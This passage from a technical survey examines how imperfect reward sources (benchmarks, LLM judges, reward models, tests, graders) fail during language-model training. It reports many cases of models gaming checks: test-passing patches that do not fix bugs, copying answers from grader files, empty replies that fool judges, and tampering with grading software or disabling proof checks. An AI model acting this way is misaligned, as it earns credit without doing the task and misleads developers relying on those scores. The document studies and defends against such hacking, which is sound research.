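They ran automatic checks for such faults on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total, and got 4,833 findings. The number of faulty problems is smaller, because many findings are only warnings, such as a division where the statement doesn't rule out a zero denominator. One problem can also produce several findings, and the same problem can appear in several versions. For 398 findings, the software produced a certificate of the fault, such as a counterexample. Half of these (199) were about axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. Lean treats an axiom as already proved,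 so if a problem's file includes its own claim as an axiom, a model can "prove" the claim by citing it.

Such faults can raise or lower a model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues selected 20 problems that were impossible as stated. Two theorem-proving models solved none of them, but after the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. In ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, some statements were weaker than the original exercises, and repairing them lowered the models' scores. Errors in opposite directions could therefore partly cancel and make an overall success rate look plausible.

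Automatic checks find contradictions and risky subtractions, but they can't detect a condition that a translator left out. One study tested language models on this task with 92 problems, many with known errors. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. The whole run cost $6.86, so using a model this way is a cheap way to decide which statements an expert should read first. The expert's time remains the main cost.

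A system that translates answers into Lean and then proves them combines an imperfect translator with a nearly perfect proof checker, the Lean kernel. Gupta and Joshi report 84.5% precision for one such system, and nearly all of its wrong acceptances presumably come from the translation. Simple answer checkers reach 99% on mathematics. The two figures are for different sets of answers, but they suggest that comparing answers with a reliable key, when one exists, may be more faithful than formally proving a machine-translated statement. Formal proof is more useful when there is no key, or when a person has already written a good statement.

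### Reward models and judges

A typical benchmark for reward models contains pairs of responses to the same prompt and measures how often the model scores the better one higher. The best model that Wang and colleagues trained scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, where it led the public ranking in September 2025. Both benchmarks mostly test whether a response is correct. The researchers built PrincipleBench to test other qualities, such as clarity and lack of repetition. They used only labels on which all three annotators agreed. This excludes many labeling mistakes but also contested cases, so accuracy on ordinary responses is probably lower than on PrincipleBench.

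Judges that mark responses against a rubric also make more errors on difficult cases. Gupta and Joshi, using a panel of stronger models as the gold standard, report that one weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria on medical questions and 19.8% on science questions. On the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, 18 judges had balanced accuracies between 55.7% and 84.8%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct outputs accepted and the share of incorrect ones rejected, so guessing would give 50%.

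Judges often err by accepting too many wrong responses, but AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, erred mainly by rejecting right ones. In one set, it accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Its J is therefore about 0.59, close to the 0.50 of the language-model checker that accepted a third of wrong answers on MATH-500, although the two make very different mistakes.

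A judge's input can matter as much as its skill. When Shi and colleagues gave a judge the reference answer to a financial memo task, it awarded only half marks because the software that prepared the document had left out the charts. The judge also gave credit for chart items it could not check. Once it received the charts as images, the score rose to 0.98. Scores can also vary randomly, and three identical copies of one file received 0, 0.125 and 0.175.

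A judge's accuracy on a benchmark only roughly predicts training results. Gupta and Joshi found that judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But a judge that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker improved training results by just 0.8 points, and a checklist judge trained better policies than specialised reward models that had beaten it on a benchmark.

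The Qwen Team's rubric judge agreed with people more closely on the ranking of models than on individual comparisons. *The Verification Horizon* describes 671 web development tasks that eight models attempted. For each task, the judge received screenshots, the source code and a checklist of about 26 items. The researchers ranked the models by the judge's scores and compared this ranking with one from human evaluations. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.81 with one language model as the judge and 0.905 with another. But the verdicts matched people's in only 34% to 41% of 15,698 individual comparisons.

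The paper's second measure, Kendall's tau, shows that one judge ordered four of the 28 possible pairs of the eight models differently from people, and the other ordered three differently. Each model's rank depends on hundreds of tasks, over which random errors largely cancel, so a judge with even a weak tendency to prefer better pages can produce a good ranking.

Ties may explain why the match rates of 34% to 41% are below the 50% that a coin toss would achieve on comparisons with two possible outcomes. If people called 40% of comparisons ties and the judge, which adds up many items, almost never did, it could match them on at most about 60% of comparisons. A match rate of 38% would then mean agreement on about 63% of the comparisons in which people had a preference. The paper gives no breakdown that would confirm this. The judge with the better ranking also had the lower match rate, but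 its ranking was better by just one pair of models.

The two judges ranked the models almost identically, reversing at most one of the 28 pairs. They agreed more closely with each other than either did with people, so part of their difference from people must be a shared bias, which adding a second judge of this kind would not correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result, in which the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that their combined votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

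Individual comparisons matter more for training than the model ranking does. GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt from the same policy, and these probably differ less in quality than responses from eight different models. Random errors in these comparisons average out over many updates, but the shared bias remains. The Qwen Team's claim that judges are faithful is therefore well supported for ranking models on web development but much less so for choosing between two web pages.

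### Verdicts on stronger models

A judge's error rates also depend on which model wrote the responses. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 language models judge one another's responses without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math responses from Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a newer and stronger one. The study used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so both models' mistakes came from the same set of problems. The same decline appeared for nearly all the judges, and also on questions about general knowledge and logic.

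This seems to happen because weak and strong models make different kinds of mistakes. Weak models often contradict themselves or make visible slips. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, so the response looks sound. Zhou and colleagues had another language model look for surface-level errors in the responses, and it found fewer as the models got stronger.

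This decline can be hard to see in a precision figure. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of right responses from both models, and the weaker model is right 40% of the time and the stronger one 85%. If 66% of the weaker model's accepted responses are right and 87% of the stronger model's are, precision has gone up. But accepted responses are right more often than the model's responses overall by 26 percentage points for the weaker model and by less than two for the stronger one, and J has fallen from 0.63 to 0.12. By the 1/J² rule, a developer would need about 28 times as many labels to get the same information.

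Judges also often reject correct answers to difficult problems. In the same experiments, Gupta and Joshi found that judges rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A judge without an answer key often solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the response. Zhou and colleagues found that the judge had made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1% of the cases where it wrongly rejected a response to a hard problem.

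A stronger judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard problems, or with responses from strong models, replacing a 7-billion-parameter judge with GPT-4o made little difference. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and today's best judges would surely catch more of the same mistakes. But developers want to judge today's policies, whose mistakes are probably subtler too.

Checkers that compare final answers with an answer key are less vulnerable, because the quality of the reasoning cannot influence them. They mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Precision stays close to 1, but Huang and colleagues found that recall was lower for stronger models, because these solve harder problems whose answers are longer and have more equivalent forms. A stronger policy therefore loses reward for some of its correct answers to harder problems.

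These recall and rejection rates come from comparing different models, and a policy trained against a particular judge may change in different ways than a newer model does. An agreement study also has too few examples to rule out rare errors. If a checker accepts none of 1,000 wrong answers, its false positive rate could be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a training run with 256,000 scores, half of them for wrong answers, would give 384 undeserved rewards. Those rewards hardly matter if the errors are random, but they may multiply if the policy can learn to trigger them, and a developer can't determine which will happen by counting errors on ordinary outputs.

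## Attack studies on fixed checkers

An attack study is a search for errors that are too rare or unusual to show up in an agreement study. Researchers keep the checker fixed while a person or a program looks for wrong outputs that it accepts. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to score robots, lists this kind of search as one of three ways to test a checker. The other two are measuring its agreement with people and training a policy on it.

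A successful attack proves that the checker has a false positive that somebody can find, while a failed one shows only that this attacker, with its knowledge and number of tries, did not find any. The success rate also depends on the instructions. If researchers tell a model to cheat, the rate measures what the checker can be made to accept, but if they only give it the task, the rate also reflects how inclined the model is to take shortcuts.

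### Tests

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) attacked the tests of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, a language model received the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran the patches against the tests, then compared the behavior of those that passed with that of the reference fix on further inputs. A task counted as hackable if at least one patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the reference fix.

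Claude Sonnet 4 hacked 22.4% of the tasks, at about three cents per task. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 hacked 57.8% on average over three runs, and 71% in at least one of them. Some of the patches worked only for the exact values in the tests. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference fix, its rate fell to 32.0%. Repairing a small bug is often the shortest way to pass the tests, and 31% of the model's passing patches in this setting were the correct fix.

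A patch that differs from the reference may still be valid. Counting only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. The tasks come from only two of the benchmark's twelve repositories, so the rates may not hold for the rest.

The $3.60 procedure that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from the first version of this study, in which a language-model judge counted nine of eleven tasks as repaired. Rajan later ran the new tests and found that only eight of the eleven tasks had been hackable and that the procedure had repaired two of those. This was partly due to a software error that gave the test writer the wrong patches to block. But another run with the right patches repaired only one task, although the judge counted seven.

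Repairs went better once Rajan accepted a new test only if the reference fix passed it and the wrong patch failed it. This produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in SWE-smith, a public collection of data for training coding agents. Each test blocks a patch already found, and the next attacker may find another. For SWE-bench Pro V2, a revised benchmark, engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of 731 tasks. At $100 an hour, that is about $84 per repaired or removed task. Rajan attacked 100 tasks in the revised benchmark and hacked 23 of them.

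Attacks can also miss flaws that a simpler method finds. On a benchmark of scientific tasks, an agent told to beat the grader, with an hour per task, failed on all 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then corrupted correct outputs in standard ways, such as scaling the numbers or adding noise, and ran them through the graders of 40 tasks. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks to a table with its main results missing.

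### Graders in working environments

An agent that can edit files and run programs may attack the software around the tests as well as the tests themselves. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks without showing them the graders. The models hacked 323, or 16%. One task, which asked for a virtual display, had three unrelated loopholes that would each need a separate fix.

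The researchers therefore repaired graders in a loop. One model attacks the grader, a second patches it, and a third attempts the task honestly to check that the patch has not made the grader too strict. On KernelBench, which asks for fast programs for graphics processors, this reduced the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks from 76% to 0%, even though a weaker model had made the repairs. All KernelBench tasks share one grader, so each repair protects every task. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, each with its own grader, the rate fell only from 39% to 17%.

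In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) moved each grader into a separate environment that the agent could not modify, then ran a similar loop. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| Graders | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed | Attacks that succeed when the attacker can read the grader |
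|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| After separation | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After the repair loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Separation stopped more than half of the attacks by an agent that couldn't read the grader, but hardly any by one that could. After the full loop, the agent that could read the grader still succeeded nearly two thirds of the time. A policy in training usually can't read its grader, but it receives thousands of verdicts and may gradually learn what passes, so its attacks may succeed at a rate between those of the two agents.

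Stricter repairs can also reject good work. When Zeng and colleagues made a single round of repairs without checking them against honest solutions, the informed attacker's success rate fell to 72.5%, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, to 83.0%. With the checks, the same method kept the honest rate at 93.8% but let 83.3% of informed attacks through. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues tested repairs against only the reference solution, and the loop blocked a legitimate way of compiling code along with the real exploits.

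Some developers now attack their graders before releasing a benchmark. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, describe a grader that repeated the same inputs across timed runs and so credited one function with a 194-fold speedup, compared with 38-fold for the reference solution. They fixed the grader by changing the inputs for every run.

### Shortcuts that models take unprompted

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data or searching logs, without mentioning cheating to them. As is common practice, the environments stored grading scripts and related files where the models could read them. The share of runs containing an exploit, such as copying answers from a file meant for the grader, ranged from 0% to 13.9% across models.

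These figures count exploits, which Thaman identified from records of what the agent did, so they are not false positive rates. A run that copied a correct answer counts as an exploit even though its output is correct. Rewarding that run would still teach a policy to look for answers instead of working them out.

On harder versions of the tasks with the same loopholes, the exploit rate rose for all 13 models and reached 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained mainly by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model but was trained differently, exploited only 0.6% of the standard tasks. The two models differ in more than reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

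Thaman took simple precautions, restricting access to files, protecting the grading software and checking output formats more strictly. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs on average, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

Rates can be much higher when researchers plant the loopholes. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid loopholes in text-based games, and 12 models used them in 17.2% of three-game runs on average. Explicitly forbidding hacks made them less common but did not stop them. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven agents took planted shortcuts in 57.1% of their runs on machine-learning tasks, often after recognising that the result would be invalid. The range from 0% to 57.1% probably reflects both how visible the shortcuts were and how willing each model was to use them.

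### Judges

An LLM judge can accept a reply that contains no answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested judges on ten replies that each contained only a blank space, a punctuation mark or a phrase announcing a solution. The judges also saw the question and the correct answer, so they only had to notice that the reply did not match. Gupta and Joshi report average false positive rates of 6.0% for GPT-o1, 14.6% for GPT-4o, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 80.6% for Llama-3-70B.

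The average reward for an empty reply is the judge's false positive rate, while the average for an honest attempt is roughly the policy's chance of solving the problem. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, empty replies therefore receive more reward than honest attempts on problems the policy solves less than about two thirds of the time. With GPT-o1, that threshold falls to 6%. A policy could do better than these averages by learning which reply works best, and the highest single false positive rate was 95.1%.

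Larger judges were often easier to fool. On questions from many subjects, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted 9.0% of the empty replies, while the 72-billion-parameter version accepted 51.4%. A capable judge may solve the question itself and then compare the reference answer with its own solution instead of with the reply. Consistent with this, judges were much harder to fool when Zhao and colleagues left the question out of the prompt. But leaving it out may make a judge less faithful, because the question is sometimes needed to determine whether two answers are equivalent.

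The researchers fixed the flaw by retraining. They shortened 20,000 model-written solutions to their first sentence, labelled them as incorrect and added them to 160,000 existing training examples. The resulting judges accepted almost none of the ten replies, and the smaller one still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers (kappa 0.90).

This protects against replies similar to those in training. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a program searched for short additions that would make a judge output yes. The best ones raised the false positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, but additions that looked like ordinary text reached at most 58%. After the researchers trained judges to resist these additions, a new search found others that worked 8.75% to 31% of the time.

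### Reward models

*HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of responses, one good and one altered to earn an undeserved score. The models scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When the alteration removed expressions of doubt, one model scored the good response higher in only 21.4% of pairs. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of attack. The paper proposes a repair that edits the layer producing the score.

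A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole response. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) edited mathematical solutions to test such models. Harmless rewording changed the scores by less than 0.1 in most cases, as it should. A good checker would penalise a false assumption heavily, but inserting one lowered the average score by 0.78 with one model and only 0.15 with another.

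The researchers then trained a policy on the scores of a small process reward model, Skywork-1.5B, and tested it on new problems. The average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 afterwards. Rewording the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics reduced it to 0.472. This drop of 0.169 is 43% of the gain from training, and that share seems to have come from style. Little of the other 57% came from better mathematics, since the policy's accuracy on its training problems never rose above about 4%.

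### Formal checks

An attacker can target the kernel of a proof checker, the software around it or the statement to be proved. In the clearest recent case, one of Rajan's attacks on Terminal-Bench 4.1 exploited the surrounding software. The submitted file turned off the kernel's check, and the grader accepted a proof that the kernel had never examined. The bug that affected DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also bypassed the kernel. Rechecking the finished proof with a separate copy of Lean should prevent such bypasses.

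Neither case tests the kernel itself. There is little evidence on deliberate attacks against proof kernels, and no success rate to compare with those for judges and tests. The kernel's small size is a reason to expect few bugs, but it doesn't show how often attacks would succeed.

An attack on the statement can work without a bug if the translation is faulty, as with the trivially true claim about a company's profit. Other exact checks can have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles in which a model had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether the rule gave the right labels for the listed examples. On up to 74% of the hard puzzles, one trained model listed the labels instead of giving a general rule.

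### Human raters

A comparable study of human raters would insert known errors into what the raters believed was ordinary work and count how many they missed. There is little evidence of this kind for raters of AI outputs. In the attack studies, people mostly confirm hacks that a program has already found. Zhong and colleagues checked 49 environments by hand and agreed that all of them were hackable. Rajan read 20 patches and agreed with the test runs about which ones matched the reference fix.

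Both knew they were looking for cheating, and Rajan could compare each patch with the reference. A rater who scores outputs for training usually has neither advantage. People would surely reject an empty reply, but that is little evidence that they would catch a patch that handles only the tested cases, or a proof with a subtle gap.

### How attacks differ from training

An attack may overstate the danger because the attacker has help that a policy lacks, such as instructions to cheat or part of the reference fix. Rajan hacked 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%) on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. But a strict review by language models found only 12 wrong patches (0.9%) among 1,344 passing patches that five leading models had submitted to its public leaderboard. In SWE-smith's training data, where patches were selected by whether they passed the tests, the same kind of review judged 6.9% of 873 patches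 to be wrong.

A policy may also never come across the flaw. Gupta and Joshi report a training experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge, and the policies never exploited two of them.

An attack study may understate the danger because training makes many more attempts. In the KernelBench study, attackers that could read the grader found a flaw in how it calculated speedups, but an attacker that could not read the grader missed the flaw in all 49 attempts. If a policy found such a flaw once in 10,000 attempts on average, it would have a 99.5% chance of missing it in 49. A training run with 256,000 attempts would find it about 26 times at that rate, and each success would make the next more likely.

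A policy in training can also exploit a checker in ways that the attack did not allow. Tiwari and colleagues used an optimisation program to add up to 100 tokens to flawed solutions. On new problems, this raised Skywork-1.5B's average score from 0.305 to 0.924 but slightly lowered Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's. Yet a policy trained on the Qwen model's scores soon earned the maximum score without solving anything, by writing one harmless opening sentence and stopping. The researchers had scored each solution by its worst step, so extra text could not make up for a flawed step, but the policy could avoid flawed steps by leaving out the mathematics.

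Auditing environments before training does not catch every loophole. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating agents, reports 305 fixes made during training across 114 environment repositories, even after an initial audit. Some fixes repaired broken tasks, while others closed loopholes that exposed the answer.

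## Experiments that train a model against each reward source

The most direct way to find out whether a policy will exploit a reward source is to train one on it. Researchers optimise a policy against the proxy reward and also score its outputs with a gold standard not used in training. The policy is learning the task if both scores rise, and exploiting the source if the proxy reward rises while the gold score falls.

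These experiments need a gold standard that is more trustworthy than the reward source being tested but cheap enough to score thousands of outputs. Some researchers choose tasks with exact answers, such as arithmetic, and add errors to a perfect checker, so their results come from tasks that already have a good reward. Others treat a large model's scores as correct and use a smaller model that imitates it as the reward for training. A high gold score in these experiments shows only that the large model scores the outputs highly.

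### The gold score rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard in place of human raters. This gold-standard model labelled the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each smaller reward model, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling.

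The proxy reward kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues related both to d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting one. The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. It is zero at the start and grows as the policy changes. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

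best-of-N: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α measures how much the policy gains at first, and β measures how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The researchers found the formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

In the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is 1.0 at d = 2, which takes about 150 samples. Halving β doubles the peak to 2.0 and moves it to d = 4, which takes about 24 million samples, so few developers would draw enough samples to see the score decline. Reinforcement learning reaches large distances more easily because d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.

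Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Training on four times as many new comparisons improved results, but going through the same comparisons four times did not. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model did not raise the gold score at any given distance from that model, so it had much the same effect as stopping early.

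A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. But its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is some evidence that a fixed reward source does not become easier to exploit as policies grow. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes and considered their models too weak to actively manipulate a reward model.

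They also estimated the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh labels as the policy changes. If developers divide training into k rounds and α and β stay the same in each, the final gold score rises by β · d · log k. Going from 10 rounds to 100 would only double this gain.

The same curve appears when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the policy directly on preferences between pairs of responses. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard.

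Researchers still use this design to test remedies. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) assume that much of the harm comes from responses whose advantage has the wrong sign, which makes training reinforce bad responses or suppress good ones. Their method gives a response less weight if a small change to the reward model's last layer would flip that sign. It needed no new labels and beat the alternatives under the gold standard in most settings.

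### Random errors

The theory of random errors predicts that a policy improves if J is positive and gets worse if J is negative. Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran each program on its tests, then flipped some verdicts at random before passing them to the training algorithm. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows the results after two passes through the training problems, averaged over five runs.

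| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matched the prediction in every case. At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, which J alone does not explain. Under the theory, all policies with a positive J also eventually reach the same accuracy, but two passes were too few to test that. Rad and colleagues also showed that with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, training settles at an accuracy that depends on J, so longer training does not make up for a noisy checker.

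Some policies tolerate a great deal of noise. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning training with noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that in these experiments, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 even though the rewards for 40% of the training questions were flipped, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. With correct rewards, it reached 75.85%. J is −1 on a flipped question, but the policy can still learn because much of what makes an answer right is common to many questions, and J averages 0.2 over all of them. When half of the questions were flipped, J averaged 0 and the policy learned nothing.

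Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions were flipped. The average J was then 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse. The size of the loss also depends on the training set-up. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study with a penalty for drift and a fixed amount of training found losses between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study also left out clipping, a common rule that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

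*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compared several kinds of noise over limited training runs and also found that noise mainly slows learning as long as the rewards remain informative. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping all the verdicts in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. When they replaced the artificial noise with a real language model as the checker, the best score was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter checker and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

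Another study in the survey reached the opposite conclusion, that noisy data is destructive, but it used a different kind of noise. It replaced correct answers in the answer key with wrong answers that the model itself had given. Performance fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. A model often repeats its typical mistakes, so a key made of those mistakes repeatedly rewards them, whereas random flips partly cancel out.

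### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues added systematic errors to a perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained each policy for 500 steps, then tested it on 500 new sums. The table shows the share of correct answers for Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, an open model from another family.

| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
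| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start of its response and then did the sum much as before. It soon received full reward for every response, so the reward gave no incentive for further improvement. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a program and then made up the output, because it could not run code. Training reinforced this habit and destroyed the policy's ability to do the sums.

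To find out what separates a plateau from a collapse, the researchers trained 51 more policies, each with a different three-word trigger. The outcome depended on how often the trigger appeared before training and on whether responses containing it were more or less accurate than average. They measured the second property by the average advantage a perfect checker would give those responses. Responses containing "reason step by" or "let me verify" were less accurate than average, with similar average advantages of −0.13 and −0.14, but "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses and "let me verify" in only 5.9%. Rewarding "reason step by" led the policy to repeat the prompt instead of answering, and accuracy fell to 2%. With "let me verify", accuracy reached 89% because the policy learned to do the sums before the phrase could spread.

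The false positive rate before training therefore predicted the outcome poorly. In another comparison, Egashira and colleagues started with a checker that accepted answers slightly above or slightly below the right one, then made it reject those on one side. Training with the stricter checker produced worse policies, apparently because they learned to err consistently in one direction.

A trigger that works only some of the time is less dangerous. When "python" got a wrong answer rewarded 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the trigger. By the earlier arithmetic for audits, a trigger that works half of the time earns less reward than honest attempts once those succeed more than half of the time. Presumably the policy reached that point before it had come to rely on the trigger.

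The researchers also used the perfect checker at regular intervals during training. For errors that caused a plateau, using it at one step in ten brought accuracy close to normal, though later than usual. For "python", one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the perfect checker at every second step. In a run of 500 steps with 256 responses each, that is 64,000 trusted verdicts, whereas about 72 audits per run were enough in Moya and colleagues' simpler experiment. In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted every response, so the policy learned only from the steps that used the perfect checker.

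Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses in a 32-billion-parameter model. But they had chosen the errors themselves, and a single word that guarantees acceptance is an unusually simple trick. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested checkers closer to those developers might build. Their policy had to predict whether a set of access rules would allow or block an AI agent's action, and identify which features of the situation explained the decision. There were only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered.

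One checker tested whether the features the policy cited were enough to determine the decision, but not whether they were all relevant. The policy learned to cite more and more features. In one response late in training, it cited eight when three would have been enough. The proxy reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to an average of 0.871.

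A checker that tested only the decision failed in another way. Nearly every response had the right decision from the start, so all the responses in a group usually got the same reward, and 137 of the 150 training steps provided no learning signal.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two prepared explanations. This rate, together with whether the checker tended to overrate or underrate explanations, predicted the kind of failure, but predicting when rewards would become uniform required a short trial run. At a given rate of wrong preferences, checkers that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage. Later runs with other models and settings confirmed that the checker for sufficient features did harm, but the amount varied too much to predict.

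### Tests

The errors in real test suites can be much less harmful than deliberately planted ones. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two sets of policies on the same 250 short Python problems from MBPP. One set earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other by passing about a hundred automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang chose the main analyses in advance so that the results could not influence the choice.

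The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new problems, with the larger suite as the gold standard, policies trained on the original tests solved only 0.20 percentage points fewer than the others. The true difference is unlikely to be more than 0.75 points.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests but failed the larger suite, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Such programs were as common in the first training steps as in later ones, and the untrained model wrote the same ones. So the policies were being rewarded for mistakes they would have made anyway, rather than for a trick they had discovered.

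Gupta and Joshi describe a different outcome in a study by Helff and colleagues, which used the logic puzzles where models list the labels instead of finding the general rule. The proxy and true rewards diverged after about 250 training steps, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. When the checker also tested answers on a disguised version of the puzzle, the gap stayed close to zero.

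The two results are compatible. A wrong program that happens to pass three tests on one MBPP problem does not help on the next, so training has little to generalise. Listing the labels, by contrast, works on every puzzle and is easier than finding the rule. Zhang's policies were also small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and trained for only 400 steps. Extending training to 800 steps did not increase errors, but a stronger policy might find a trick that works across many problems, such as hard-coding the answers to visible tests.

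A policy that can edit the software that grades it can earn reward without solving the problem. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, eventually hacked its grader in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Its first attempts at tampering failed, and it went back to solving problems for a while before it succeeded. In another experiment, two of eight models learned to tamper through reinforcement learning alone. When the researchers first trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacks, and then applied reinforcement learning, two of the six began to tamper within 100 steps and their true performance collapsed.

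### Judges

Some policies learn to give the empty replies that fool judges. Gupta and Joshi report that by the end of one training run, 94.26% of the policy's outputs were "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into blank outputs and within about 170 steps. The ten runs differed only in their random numbers, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a judge is safe. Retraining the judge on known tricks prevented these collapses.

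Rubrics make such crude tricks harder, but a weak judge still credits points that a response does not earn. One study trained policies on medical rubrics and used a panel of stronger models to check the points the policies gained. With a weak judge, the share of new points that were wrongly credited rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, there was no such trend. However, when other judges compared the responses without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge had applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric left out much of what makes a response good.

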